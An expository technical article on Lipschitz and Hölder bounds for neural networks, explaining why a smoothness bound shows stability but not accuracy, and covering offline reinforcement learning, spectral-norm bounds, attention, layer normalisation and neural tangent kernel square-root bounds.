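# Input-distance bounds on neural network outputs and their use in reinforcement learning

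## What an input-distance bound says, and what it leaves open

An input-distance bound limits how much a function's output can change when its input moves by a given distance. Here the function is a neural network, a program with many weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. People mostly want to use a network on inputs outside that set. If a new input is close to one of the examples, the bound limits how much the network's outputs for the two can differ. Researchers use these bounds to study whether small disturbances to an image can change how a classifier labels it. They also use them in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow, to argue that predictions near the training data can be trusted.

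That second use needs more than the bound itself. An input-distance bound limits how much a function's outputs can differ between two inputs, but it doesn't show that the function is correct at either one. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from the bound to a conclusion about correctness.

### Distance, and two kinds of bound

An input to a network is a list of numbers. A norm measures the distance between two inputs by turning the list of their differences into a single number. The Euclidean norm squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root, so two inputs that differ only by 0.03 in one coordinate and 0.04 in another are 0.05 apart. Adding the absolute differences would give 0.07, and taking the largest would give 0.04. Distances here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

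A function f satisfies a Lipschitz bound with constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

where the double bars stand for the norm. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works. For a differentiable function on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the constant equals the length of the steepest gradient, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out. Take the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that some networks apply inside their layers. It is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so its constant is 1/4. Earlier papers gave 1, Luo and colleagues point out. A bound of 1 still holds for the sigmoid, but it allows four times more movement than the curve can make.

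A constant is global if it holds everywhere and local if it holds in a stated region. The function x² has no global constant, because its slope grows without limit. Its local constant is 2 between −1 and 1, and 20 between −10 and 10. A local constant is usually smaller and so more useful, provided that both inputs lie in the region. In *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) estimated local constants in many small neighbourhoods of a classifier's input space. They found that a training penalty on steep gradients had its strongest effect near the training data, so a small constant there does not show that the constant is also small farther away.

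Hölder continuity is the more general condition. It puts a power on the distance:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · ‖x − y‖^α

with α above 0 and at most 1. Power 1 is the Lipschitz case, and power 1/2 gives a square-root bound. The difference is large at short range. At distance 0.01 and constant 1, a Lipschitz bound allows a change of 0.01, while a square-root bound allows 0.1. To get the square-root allowance down to 0.01, the inputs must come within 0.0001 of each other. The square-root function itself, on the interval from 0 to 1, shows that the weaker condition is sometimes the only one available: it satisfies a square-root bound with constant 1 and no Lipschitz bound at all, since its slope near zero grows without limit.

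A Lipschitz constant depends on how distance is measured. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies distances by 100 and divides the constant by 100, so the bound stays the same, but other choices matter more. *Partial Action Replacement* (2025) sets the distance between any two different inputs to 1 and correctly proves a Lipschitz constant of 2/(1 − γ) for a quantity that can only range between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). That constant is the width of the range, and with this measure of distance every input outside the data is equally far from it.

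### A corridor with two ends

A toy example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the field's basic vocabulary. A program moves through a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. The cell it occupies is the state, and in each state it can take one of two actions, up or down. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and either exit ends the run. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go down".

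The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. The Q function gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking that action and then following a given policy. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, going down is worth 1 from the bottom cell, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the top cell. Going up from the middle cell takes two extra moves, so it is worth 0.729. With γ = 0, only the final step down has any value, because only the next reward counts.

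Those are values of the true Q function. A program with no model of the corridor has to estimate them, and the estimate is the learned Q function. In Murphy's account, the first run to reach the bottom exit sets the estimate for "down from the bottom cell" to 1. On the next run, the estimate for "down from the middle cell" becomes the reward of 0 plus 0.9 × 1, which is 0.9. The run after that gives the top cell 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Training an estimate on targets that contain the program's own estimates for later states is called bootstrapping. It works well here because each new target uses an estimate that is already correct.

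In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed dataset and never interacts with the environment. Hospital records are a typical case, because letting a half-trained policy experiment on patients could harm them. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that learning this way is difficult because improving on the recorded behaviour requires estimating what would have happened under actions that nobody took.

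Suppose the log's only moves from the middle cell are downward. Then "up" is an out-of-distribution (OOD) action there, meaning that the dataset contains few or no examples of it for that state. A network will still output a value for it, say 3, when the true value is 0.729. A learning rule that bootstraps from the action with the highest estimated value now computes a target of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for "down from the top cell", whose true value is 0.81. This estimate goes wrong even though the log contains that move. A program with access to the corridor would try going up and could use the result to correct the 3, but an offline program gets no new data.

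Most control problems have continuous quantities. If the corridor becomes a rail, with the state a position along it and the action a push of any strength, each state-action pair is a point with coordinates. We can then measure how far a pair is from the nearest pair in the log. A small distance alone is not enough reason to trust the network's output.

### Two claims

A Lipschitz bound on a network directly implies that the learned function is stable, meaning that it gives similar outputs at two nearby inputs. By itself, the bound does not imply that the learned function is accurate, meaning close to the true function, at an input outside the training data.

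The simplest demonstration is a constant function, which Rosca and colleagues describe as very smooth but not very useful. A network that outputs 50 for every position and every push has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so no network could be more stable. But its output is wrong by at least 49 everywhere on the rail, where the true values lie between 0 and 1.

The failure can also occur with a reasonable network. Adding 50 to every output of a learned Q function that is exactly right doesn't change the differences between outputs, so it doesn't change any Lipschitz or Hölder constant either. No information about a network's smoothness can therefore distinguish the correct function from the shifted one.

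### Joining them

Inferring accuracy from stability requires two more facts, one about the network at a training point and one about the world. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026), which proposes lowering value estimates in proportion to their distance from the data, gives the full argument.

Let x be the state-action pair in question, n the nearest pair in the dataset and d the distance between them. Write Q̂ for the learned Q function and Q for the true one. The error at x splits exactly into three differences:

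Q̂(x) − Q(x) = [Q̂(x) − Q̂(n)] + [Q̂(n) − Q(n)] + [Q(n) − Q(x)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so this much is bookkeeping. The triangle inequality then gives a limit, because the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. If the learned function has Lipschitz constant L̂, the opening bracket is at most L̂d. Call the error at the training point ε. If the true function has Lipschitz constant L, the closing bracket is at most Ld. Together:

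|Q̂(x) − Q(x)| ≤ L̂d + ε + Ld

With a learned constant of 10, a true constant of 5, a distance of 0.1 and a training error of 0.2, the error at x is at most 10 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.7.

No smaller bound follows from those four numbers. If the estimate starts 0.2 too high at n and rises by 1 on the way to x, while the true value falls by 0.5, the error is exactly 1.7. Whether a bound of 1.7 is useful depends on the scale of the values. It is a tight guarantee when they run into the hundreds, but it is worthless on the rail, where guessing 0.5 for everything is never off by more than 0.5.

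The derivation works for any training point, and the nearest one does not always give the best limit. A point at distance 0.11 with no error gives 15 × 0.11 = 1.65, which is lower than the 1.7 from the nearest point. If the network satisfies only a square-root bound with constant 10, its term for the nearest point rises from 1 to 10 × √0.1, about 3.2, and the total rises from 1.7 to about 3.9.

### What each premise carries

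Without a limit on the learned function, the network can match the truth at every training point and still spike to 1,000 between them, so an input's closeness to the data guarantees nothing about the output. This is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning than in ordinary prediction, because a policy that takes the action with the highest estimate will land on such spikes more often than by chance. Levine and colleagues attribute part of the gap between training data and later use to this maximisation.

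The need for a limit on how fast the true function can change is easier to overlook. Suppose a cart is near the edge of a table. A push of 0.50 leaves it on the table, with a true value of 0.8, and a push of 0.51 sends it over, with a true value of 0. The log contains the gentler push, and the network estimates its value exactly and is flat around it. Its estimate for the stronger push is therefore also about 0.8, which is wrong by 0.8 at a distance of 0.01. The true function's constant must be at least 80, which cannot be determined from any property of the network. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) gives a one-line example, in which the state doubles at each step, where no finite constant exists. Wanjari defends the smoothness of both functions by pointing to the structure of neural networks, but that supports only the smoothness of the learned function,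 because the true function depends on the physical system, here the cart and the table.

The remaining term is ε, the error at the training point, which Wanjari assumes is small because the network trains on that data. This would be reasonable in ordinary prediction, where the training examples contain the right answers, but with bootstrapping they don't. Training reduces the Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and its target (the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next step). *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that this gap can be a poor measure of the distance to the true value.

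Their simplest case has two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The dataset contains only the transition from the first state to the second. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the network assigns 90 to the first state and 100 to the second. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 100 = 90, which matches the estimate. The Bellman error is therefore zero, even though the estimate is off by 90 at a point inside the dataset.

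Even with complete data, the value error can be much larger than the Bellman error. If every estimate is 1 above the true value, the Bellman error is only 1 − γ, or 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99, because the estimate and its target are wrong in the same direction. A uniform shift therefore barely changes the training error, and it doesn't change the smoothness constant at all. Fujimoto and colleagues calculate that, at the same discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. In standard benchmark tasks, they also trained networks to minimise the Bellman error directly, using data from a different policy. The networks reached almost zero Bellman error but still had large value errors on the dataset's own state-action pairs.

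The 0.2 in the worked example would therefore have to come from something like the discounted rewards that followed, summed over whole runs of the policy in question, and not from a training curve. An offline dataset collected with another policy may not contain any such runs.

### Continuity without a number

Continuity guarantees that for any tolerance there is some distance within which a network's output changes by less than that tolerance, but it doesn't specify how large that distance is. People often argue informally, without giving constants, that the output should be about right because the network is continuous and the new input is close to the data. This doesn't even show that the output is close to the network's outputs on the data.

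For any positive distance, however small, some continuous function changes by 100 within it. Suppose a function is 0 at x = 0, rises in a straight line to 100 at x = w, and stays there. It is continuous for every positive w. If w is 0.01, moving the input from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 100. If w is one millionth, moving the input from 0 to one millionth produces the same change.

Calling a function Lipschitz does not fix this unless the constant is specified. Each of those functions is Lipschitz, with constant 100/w. So is every finite network that alternates linear layers with the usual activation functions, since each layer has a finite constant and, as Rosca and colleagues note, the product of the layers' constants is a valid constant for the whole network. The property therefore does not distinguish a well-behaved network from one with a spike next to every data point. *Beyond Penalization*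 (2026), for example, assumes a constant L_Q for the learned Q function in an offline setting without fixing its size. If L_Q is 10, the estimated value of an action at distance 0.1 from the data can differ from that of the nearest action in the data by at most 1, but if L_Q is 10,000, the limit is 1,000.

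## Proofs for finite networks: weight norms and input size

The weights of a trained network can be used to calculate an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The calculation takes a few lines and works for most ordinary networks, but the bound is often much larger than the constant. Attention, the central component of the transformer networks behind language models, has no such bound unless the size of its inputs is limited.

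### From one layer to the whole network

A layer of an ordinary network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed list b, called the bias. It then applies an activation function to each number. The most common one, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer usually has no activation function.

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, build the bound one layer at a time. The linear step maps two inputs x and y to Wx + b and Wy + b, which differ by W(x − y) because the bias cancels. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. The two results are therefore at most ‖W‖ · ‖x − y‖ apart. Some pair of distinct inputs always reaches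 this bound, so ‖W‖ is exactly the Lipschitz constant of the linear step.

The ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it never moves two numbers further apart. Two positive numbers keep their difference, and two negative numbers both become 0. A positive and a negative number move closer together. For example, 3 and −2, which are 5 apart, become 3 and 0, which are 3 apart.

The distance between the two outputs of the first layer is the distance between the two inputs of the second, so the factors multiply. For a network with K layers:

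‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖ · ‖x − y‖

A network with five layers of weight norm 3 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 3⁵ = 243, so two inputs 0.01 apart have outputs at most 2.43 apart. With ten such layers, the bound on the constant is 59,049. With ten layers of norm 0.9, it is about 0.35, so the outputs are closer together than the inputs.

Estimating a spectral norm takes little computation. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by W and then by its transpose turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most, and a few rounds usually give a good estimate. Gouk and colleagues show how to do the same for convolutional layers, which image networks use, without writing out their very large matrices. Many networks also contain residual blocks, which add their input to the output of the layers inside them. The added copy changes by as much as the input does, so Luo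 and colleagues give such a block a bound of 1 plus the constant of the part inside it. Ten successive residual blocks whose inner parts each have constant 1 therefore have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

### Why the product is usually too large

The product is a tight bound only if a single small change to the input gets the maximum stretch at every layer and no ReLU removes any of it. Very small networks show how this can fail.

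Consider a network with one input, two hidden units of weight 1, and output weights +1 and −1. Both hidden units compute ReLU(x), so the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0 for every input, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The hidden layer can turn a change of 1 in the input into a change of (1, 1), which has length √2, so its norm is √2. The output layer also has norm √2, but it stretches a change that much only when the two units move in opposite directions, which these two never do. The product of the norms is √2 · √2 = 2, because neither norm reflects the cancellation.

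If the hidden weights are instead 1 and −1 and both output weights are 1, the network computes the absolute value of x. The product is again 2, but the slope is never steeper than 1, because the two hidden units are never active at the same time. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) describes the general case. A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same units are active. Its matrix on that region is the product of the weight matrices, with zeros in the columns that belong to inactive units. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among all these matrices.

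The bound can also be loose because layers stretch in different directions. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, both have norm 3 and the product bound is 9. Together they multiply each coordinate by 0.3, so the true constant is 0.3, a thirtieth of the bound.

The product of weight norms can differ between networks that compute the same function. A network with hidden weights 1 and 1 and output weights 1 and 1 computes 2 · ReLU(x), and its product is 2, which equals its steepest slope. Multiplying one hidden weight by 10 and dividing the matching output weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged but raises the product to 10.1. A large product is therefore weak evidence that a network is steep.

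The bound can be much smaller if it only has to hold within a region of inputs. For example, the network ReLU(x) + 9 · ReLU(x − 5) has a weight-norm product of about 12.8 and a true Lipschitz constant of 10, its slope above x = 5. For inputs between 0 and 4, the second unit receives values between −5 and −1, so it stays off. Dropping its weights gives a product of 1 for that region. In larger networks, we can similarly calculate the range of values each unit can receive, drop the units that must be off, and multiply the norms of the remaining weights. As the region grows, fewer units are certain to stay off, and the bound rises towards the full product.

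The smaller constant is valid only if both inputs lie in the region. In this network, the inputs 4.9 and 5.1 are 0.2 apart, but their outputs, 4.9 and 6.0, differ by 1.1. Applying the constant computed for inputs below 5 to this pair would give an incorrect bound of 0.2.

The exact Lipschitz constant would avoid this looseness, but computing it is NP-hard even for ordinary networks, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), so no known method is fast for every network. A hundred ReLUs have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, and each combination that some input produces has its own matrix.

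### Large inputs to a ReLU network

The derivation of the product bound does not depend on the size of x or y, so a plain ReLU network has one Lipschitz constant for all inputs. The bound on the change in output is the same between inputs 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 as between 0 and 1. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so its slope has a maximum, whereas the slope of x² grows without limit. The square-root bounds in the literature apply to networks of infinite width.

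The outputs can still become very large. With a constant of 243, an input of length 100 can have an output 24,300 away from the output at zero. A learned Q function can therefore give absurd values far from the data while its constant stays the same.

Input size does matter for a related bound, on how much a training step can change the outputs. In the one-weight network f(x) = wx, changing the weight by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1x, so this bound needs a cap on the inputs. Changing x by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1w, whatever x is, so a bound on how much outputs differ between inputs needs no such cap.

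### Attention needs a cap on its inputs

Attention takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all of them. To find the weights for a token, it scores that token against every token in the sequence with a dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Learned matrices transform the tokens before the scoring and before the averaging.

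A ReLU layer multiplies its input by numbers that are fixed after training, but in attention those numbers depend on the input. Kim and colleagues prove that this makes the slope unlimited. For example, suppose each token is a single number, the learned weights are all 1, and the tokens are 0, t and −t. The first token's score with every token is 0, so it gives them equal weight and its output is their average, 0. The slope of that output with respect to the first token is the variance of the tokens plus one over the number of tokens, which is 2t²/3 + 1/3. This equals 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no finite constant bounds the slope for every t.

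For example, when t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its scores with the other two tokens to 1 and −1. Softmax then gives one of them about seven times the weight of the other. Because those two tokens are so far apart, the weighted average jumps from 0 to about 57.5.

A cap on the size of the tokens restores a bound. For n tokens of length at most R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the constant is at most

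√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n)

where V is the matrix that acts on the tokens before averaging and A combines the two matrices used in scoring. With both norms equal to 1 and 100 tokens, this gives 39 for R = 1 and about 3,470 for R = 10. Once R is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the bound, and having four times as many tokens roughly doubles it. The growth with sequence length is not just slack in the proof. Castin and colleagues also prove that, when V leaves the tokens unchanged, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 up to a sequence length far beyond what they found to matter for the language models BERT and GPT-2.

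The growth with R is less typical. In the example with t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 gives it a score of 10 with the second token, which then receives more than 99.99% of the weight, and the slope drops from 6,667 to about 0.5. Castin and colleagues show that as the tokens of a sequence grow in proportion, attention usually settles on a single token and the local constant levels off at no more than ‖V‖√n. The exceptions are sequences with an exact tie for the highest score, which a token at zero always produces because its scores with all tokens are equal.

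*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) refines the bound by multiplying the term that grows with input size by a factor that depends on how the attention weights are spread. The factor reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight, and approaches 0 as the weight concentrates on one token. For the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the refined bound on the slope is about 13,300. The bound of Castin and colleagues, which has to cover every sequence of three tokens within radius 100, is about 62,450. Changing the first token to 0.1 lowers the refined bound to about 5.

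That 5 is correct, but only at one input. Moving the first token back from 0.1 to 0 takes its output from about 100 to 0, a change a thousand times the distance moved. A small slope at a training input therefore does not limit how much the output changes between that input and a neighbour, however close, unless the slope stays small at every input in between. This matters for any argument that applies sensitivity measured at the data to inputs a short distance away.

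*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), which relies on such bounds, treats the need for a cap as a minor issue because real input sets are finite. That argument is reasonable for the language models the paper studies, since a vocabulary is a finite list. A robot's possible velocities don't form a finite list, so in control problems the cap has to come from the range of the sensors or from the network's design. A cap makes the constant finite, but it can still be large.

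Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention itself. Their version scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between them, using the same learned matrix for both. It has a global constant, with a bound that grows roughly as √n · log n. They tested it on predicting the next character of a text, with a fixed learning rate. Ordinary attention reached a test loss of 1.017 at best and failed to train with more than 10 layers, while the new version trained with 18 layers and reached 1.008 at best. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, which keeps its constant at or below 1, raised the best loss slightly, to 1.029.

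### Layer normalisation

In most transformers, layer normalisation already limits the size of the inputs to attention. It subtracts the mean from one token's features and divides by their spread, √(variance + ε), where ε is a small number, such as 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. It then applies a learned scale and shift to each feature. With scales of 1 and no shift, the output for a token with 768 features has a Euclidean norm of at most √768, about 27.7, however large the input was. R then depends only on the network's parameters, as Castin and colleagues observe, so attention that follows layer normalisation has a finite constant for all inputs.

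The product must now also include a factor for the normalisation step, whose slope can be large. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) explains why with two examples. The step ignores scale, so the lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) give the same output apart from the effect of ε. If a list is shrunk by a factor of 10, a tenth of the input change therefore produces the same output change. The slope depends on the list's spread rather than its size, and a list with large entries, such as (100, 100, 100), can have no spread. The slope is at most the largest learned scale divided by the spread.

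For instance, (4, 5, 6) and (4, 6, 5) are 1.41 apart, and with scales of 1 their normalised versions are 1.73 apart. The lists (4.99, 5.00, 5.01) and (4.99, 5.01, 5.00) have the same normalised versions, if we ignore ε, but they are only 0.0141 apart. Normalisation multiplies the distance by 1.2 for the first pair and by 122 for the second, although all four lists have similar sizes.

With ε = 0.00001 and scales of 1, the slope of layer normalisation never exceeds 1/√ε, about 316. This global constant is large, and the limit for two such steps in a row is 100,000. If distance means the largest difference in any one feature, the bound Kim and colleagues prove also grows with the number of features. For 512 features it is about 162,000, and they call it loose.

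Buehlmaier tested how closely a real block follows this behaviour, using a small transformer that applies one block repeatedly. As he shrank the features entering the normalisation, the block's local constant rose from 0.24 to 981, almost exactly in inverse proportion to their spread. But the block also receives a copy of the original input on each pass, and when that copy kept its normal size, it added enough spread to hold the constant near 4. This steepness is therefore a risk where the spread becomes very small, which can be monitored by tracking the smallest spread of any token.

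Over many layers, normalisation can shrink or amplify a signal. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) multiplies the ratios of scale to spread over successive layers. For twelve layers with scales of 1, the product is 1/4,096 if the spread at each layer is 2, and 4,096 if it is 0.5. The product covers only the part of the signal that passes through the normalisations alone, and the paper cautions that it leaves out the terms that involve attention.

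Capping the features also limits the output of a network that estimates values. Suppose the network applies layer normalisation, with scales of 1 and no shift, to 256 features just before the final linear step. The feature vector's length is then at most 16, so the output differs from the bias by at most 16 times the norm of the final weights, however far the input is from the data. The estimate therefore can't grow without limit, but it can still be wrong by any amount within that range.

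### What the labels require

A smaller Lipschitz constant makes the stability claim stronger, but fitting the data limits how small it can be. The constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so the ratio for any pair is a lower bound. If a network fits two training points at distance d whose labels differ by D, its constant is at least D/d.

In the example of the cart near the edge of a table, pushes of 0.50 and 0.51 had values of 0.8 and 0, so the true function's constant had to be at least 80. If the log contains both pushes, any network that fits them must also have a constant of at least 80. If the norms of the network's layers multiply to 243, its constant is between 80 and 243.

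The network could also fit the labels less closely. If it can be wrong by up to e at each point, its constant only has to be (D − 2e)/d, which is 60 for e = 0.1. A network with a constant of 10 can change by at most 0.1 between the two pushes, so its errors there add up to at least 0.7, and one of them is at least 0.35. Lowering the learned function's constant can therefore raise the error at the training point, which is part of the error bound for a new input.

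Labels can also differ because of chance. Two patients with almost the same readings and the same treatment may have different outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a bootstrapped target usually depends on the one next state recorded in the log. If two records 0.001 apart have targets that differ by 1, a network that fits both exactly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1,000. The true Q function averages over possible outcomes and may be flat there, so fitting the noise can make the learned function steeper than the true one.

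In an experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, the bound on the constant grew as a network fitted faster-changing labels. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points from a sum of waves with between 5 and 50 cycles over the interval from 0 to 1. The network learned the slow waves first, and the spectral norms of its layers rose as it learned the faster ones. This is unsurprising because the labels set a lower limit on the constant. A wave with 50 cycles, sampled every 0.005, can take the values 0, 1, 0, −1 at successive points, so fitting it requires a constant of at least 1/0.005 = 200. For a wave with one cycle, neighbouring samples require a constant of only about 6.3. A product of spectral norms computed halfway through training may therefore be too small to bound the constant at the end.

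### "Finite" in reinforcement learning

Proofs in reinforcement learning often assume that the critic, the network that estimates values, is Lipschitz. Wanjari defends this assumption informally by appealing to the structure of neural networks. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) defend it formally in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*. Their method trains a critic to predict both returns and how returns change with the action, so their proofs need critics and policies with bounded slopes. An appendix derives the product bound for both networks when every activation function has a Lipschitz constant and every weight matrix has a finite spectral norm. They describe such assumptions as standard in this line of work.

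The argument is valid but provides no number. Every working network meets the second condition at any given moment, but the condition requires a single limit to hold throughout training, and the paper doesn't specify that limit. Debes and Tuytelaars support this condition by noting that exploding weights would have caused visible problems, such as exploding Q-values and erratic actions, and that none appeared in their experiments.

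The absence of such trouble is reasonable evidence that the weights did not diverge, but weak evidence about the size of the constant, because a plot of Q-values over time would not show a steep jump between two ordinary values. Five layers of norm 3 each would not look like divergence either, but they allow the estimate to change by 24.3 at a distance of 0.1 from the data. That bound is too loose to be useful if true values lie between 0 and 1.

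Whether this matters depends on the constant's role in the proof. Debes and Tuytelaars need only a finite constant to ensure that the slopes in their method are bounded, but their main theorem has a stricter condition. It shows that repeated updates converge if γκ is below 1, where γ is the discount factor and κ depends on how sharply the environment and the policy respond to their inputs. With γ = 0.99, κ has to be below about 1.01, and knowing that the policy has some finite constant does not establish that. They acknowledge the trade-off that, where the physics is steep, the only remedy is a lower discount factor.

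To infer from the distance between two inputs how much their values can differ, we likewise need a bound on the critic's Lipschitz constant. We can compute the product of the layers' weight norms after training or limit it during training. Gouk and colleagues limit it by scaling down a layer's weights whenever their norm exceeds a chosen cap, so the constant is at most the product of the caps. They found that small caps reduced what the network could fit, as expected from the lower limit that the labels place on the constant. With five layers capped at 2, the constant is at most 32, and the network can no longer fit both pushes at the edge of the table.

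## Proofs for infinitely wide networks: why the bound becomes a square root

The product of weight norms tends to grow as a network gets wider, even if the function gets no steeper. Take a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and no biases,

f(x) = √(2/m) · Σ v_j · ReLU(w_j · x)

where the sum runs over the units and every weight starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs have few coordinates, each layer's weights have a norm of about √m, so the product bound is about √(2m). That is 141 for 10,000 units and 1,414 for a million. Yet over random draws of the weights, the root-mean-square difference between the outputs at two inputs never exceeds the distance between them. At infinite width the product bound is useless, so proofs start instead from how gradient descent changes the network.

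### Training as a linear model

Suppose the weights start at θ₀ and training moves them to θ. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output at x rises with each weight. If the weights move only a little, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. The right-hand side is linear in the weight change, although it can be a complicated function of x. So the network behaves like a linear model with the gradient as its list of features. The feature map, written Φ, sends x to that list.

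Suppose the output at a training input n is 1 too low. Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights in the direction Φ(n). With a step size of 0.1, the output at any other input x rises by 0.1 · ⟨Φ(x), Φ(n)⟩. This dot product is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), written K(x, n), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how much a correction at one input changes the output at another.

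For an ordinary network, this is hard to work with. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it involves a sum over every weight, changes as the weights change, and depends on their random starting values.

Infinite width removes these difficulties. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of an infinitely wide network does not depend on the random draw, because it averages over infinitely many units, and that it stays constant throughout training. This is because a wide network can change its output a lot while each weight hardly moves. The weights in the network above have a typical size of 1. With 10,000 units, raising every output weight by about 0.018 raises the output at an input of length 1 by 1. With a million units, raising them by 0.0018 is enough.

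The proof that the kernel stays constant during training assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which the ReLU lacks because it has a corner. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network still gives nearly the same predictions as the kernel. The required width can be very large. In their theorem about the kernel before training, halving the permitted error multiplies the width by 16.

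### The shortest weight change that fits

A wide network has far more weights than training examples, so many different weight changes fit the data exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error finds the shortest one. Each step is a combination of the training inputs' feature vectors, so the weights never move in a direction that leaves all the training outputs as they were. The resulting function is

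f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ Y

where Y lists the labels, K is the table of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input.

This formula assumes that the untrained network outputs 0 everywhere. Jacot and colleagues show that when a network is randomly initialised instead, part of its initial function remains after training. This remainder is zero at the training inputs and random elsewhere. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) explains that averaging the predictions of infinitely many networks with different random initialisations removes it. The bounds below apply to the function in the formula, without the remainder.

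### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

For the network above, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle θ between them, in radians:

K(x, y) = ‖x‖ · ‖y‖ · [cos θ · (1 − θ/π) + cos θ · (1 − θ/π) + (sin θ)/π]

The first term in the square brackets comes from the first-layer weights w, and the other two come from the output weights v. The factor 1 − θ/π is twice the share of units that are on for both inputs.

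With a single training input of length 1 and a label of 1, the trained network's output at another input of length 1 is half the kernel value. This output is 0.998 when the angle between the inputs is 0.01 radians, 0.159 at a right angle, and 0 in the opposite direction. The output is close to the label at inputs close to the training input, but this supports only the stability claim, because the calculation doesn't involve the true function.

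The kernel also gives the distance between two feature vectors, even though at infinite width they have infinitely many entries. The squared distance is K(x, x) − 2K(x, y) + K(y, y). Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved two results about it. Their Proposition 3 is that the feature map is not Lipschitz, even if all inputs have length 1. Their Proposition 4 gives a weaker limit that does hold:

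‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ √(min(‖x‖, ‖y‖) · ‖x − y‖) + 2‖x − y‖

The table compares this limit with the exact change in the features, for pairs of inputs of equal length.

| Length of inputs | Distance | Change in first-layer features | Change in output-weight features | Total change | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0080 | 0.0001 | 0.0080 | 0.0102 |
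| 100 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 1.02 |

(The total is the square root of the sum of the two squared changes.)

From the first row to the second, the distance falls a hundredfold but the features' total change falls only about tenfold, so the ratio of feature change to distance rises from about 8 to about 80. At a distance of one millionth, the ratio is about 800, and it grows without limit as the distance shrinks toward zero (Proposition 3).

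### Where the square root comes from

The gradient with respect to an output weight v_j is √(2/m) · ReLU(w_j · x), which changes gradually as x moves. The gradient with respect to the first-layer weights w_j is √(2/m) · v_j · x if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so it jumps when x crosses the unit's boundary, the set of inputs where w_j · x = 0.

A random unit's boundary separates two inputs of length 1 at angle θ with probability θ/π. At an angle of 0.01 that is 0.32%, so about 32 of 10,000 units switch. Each unit that switches adds 2/m on average to the squared distance between the feature vectors, for a total of 2θ/π, or about 0.0064. The square root of that is 0.080, as in the table. Reducing the angle by a factor of 100 reduces the number of switching units by a factor of 100, but the distance falls only by a factor of 10 because it is the square root of a sum of squares.

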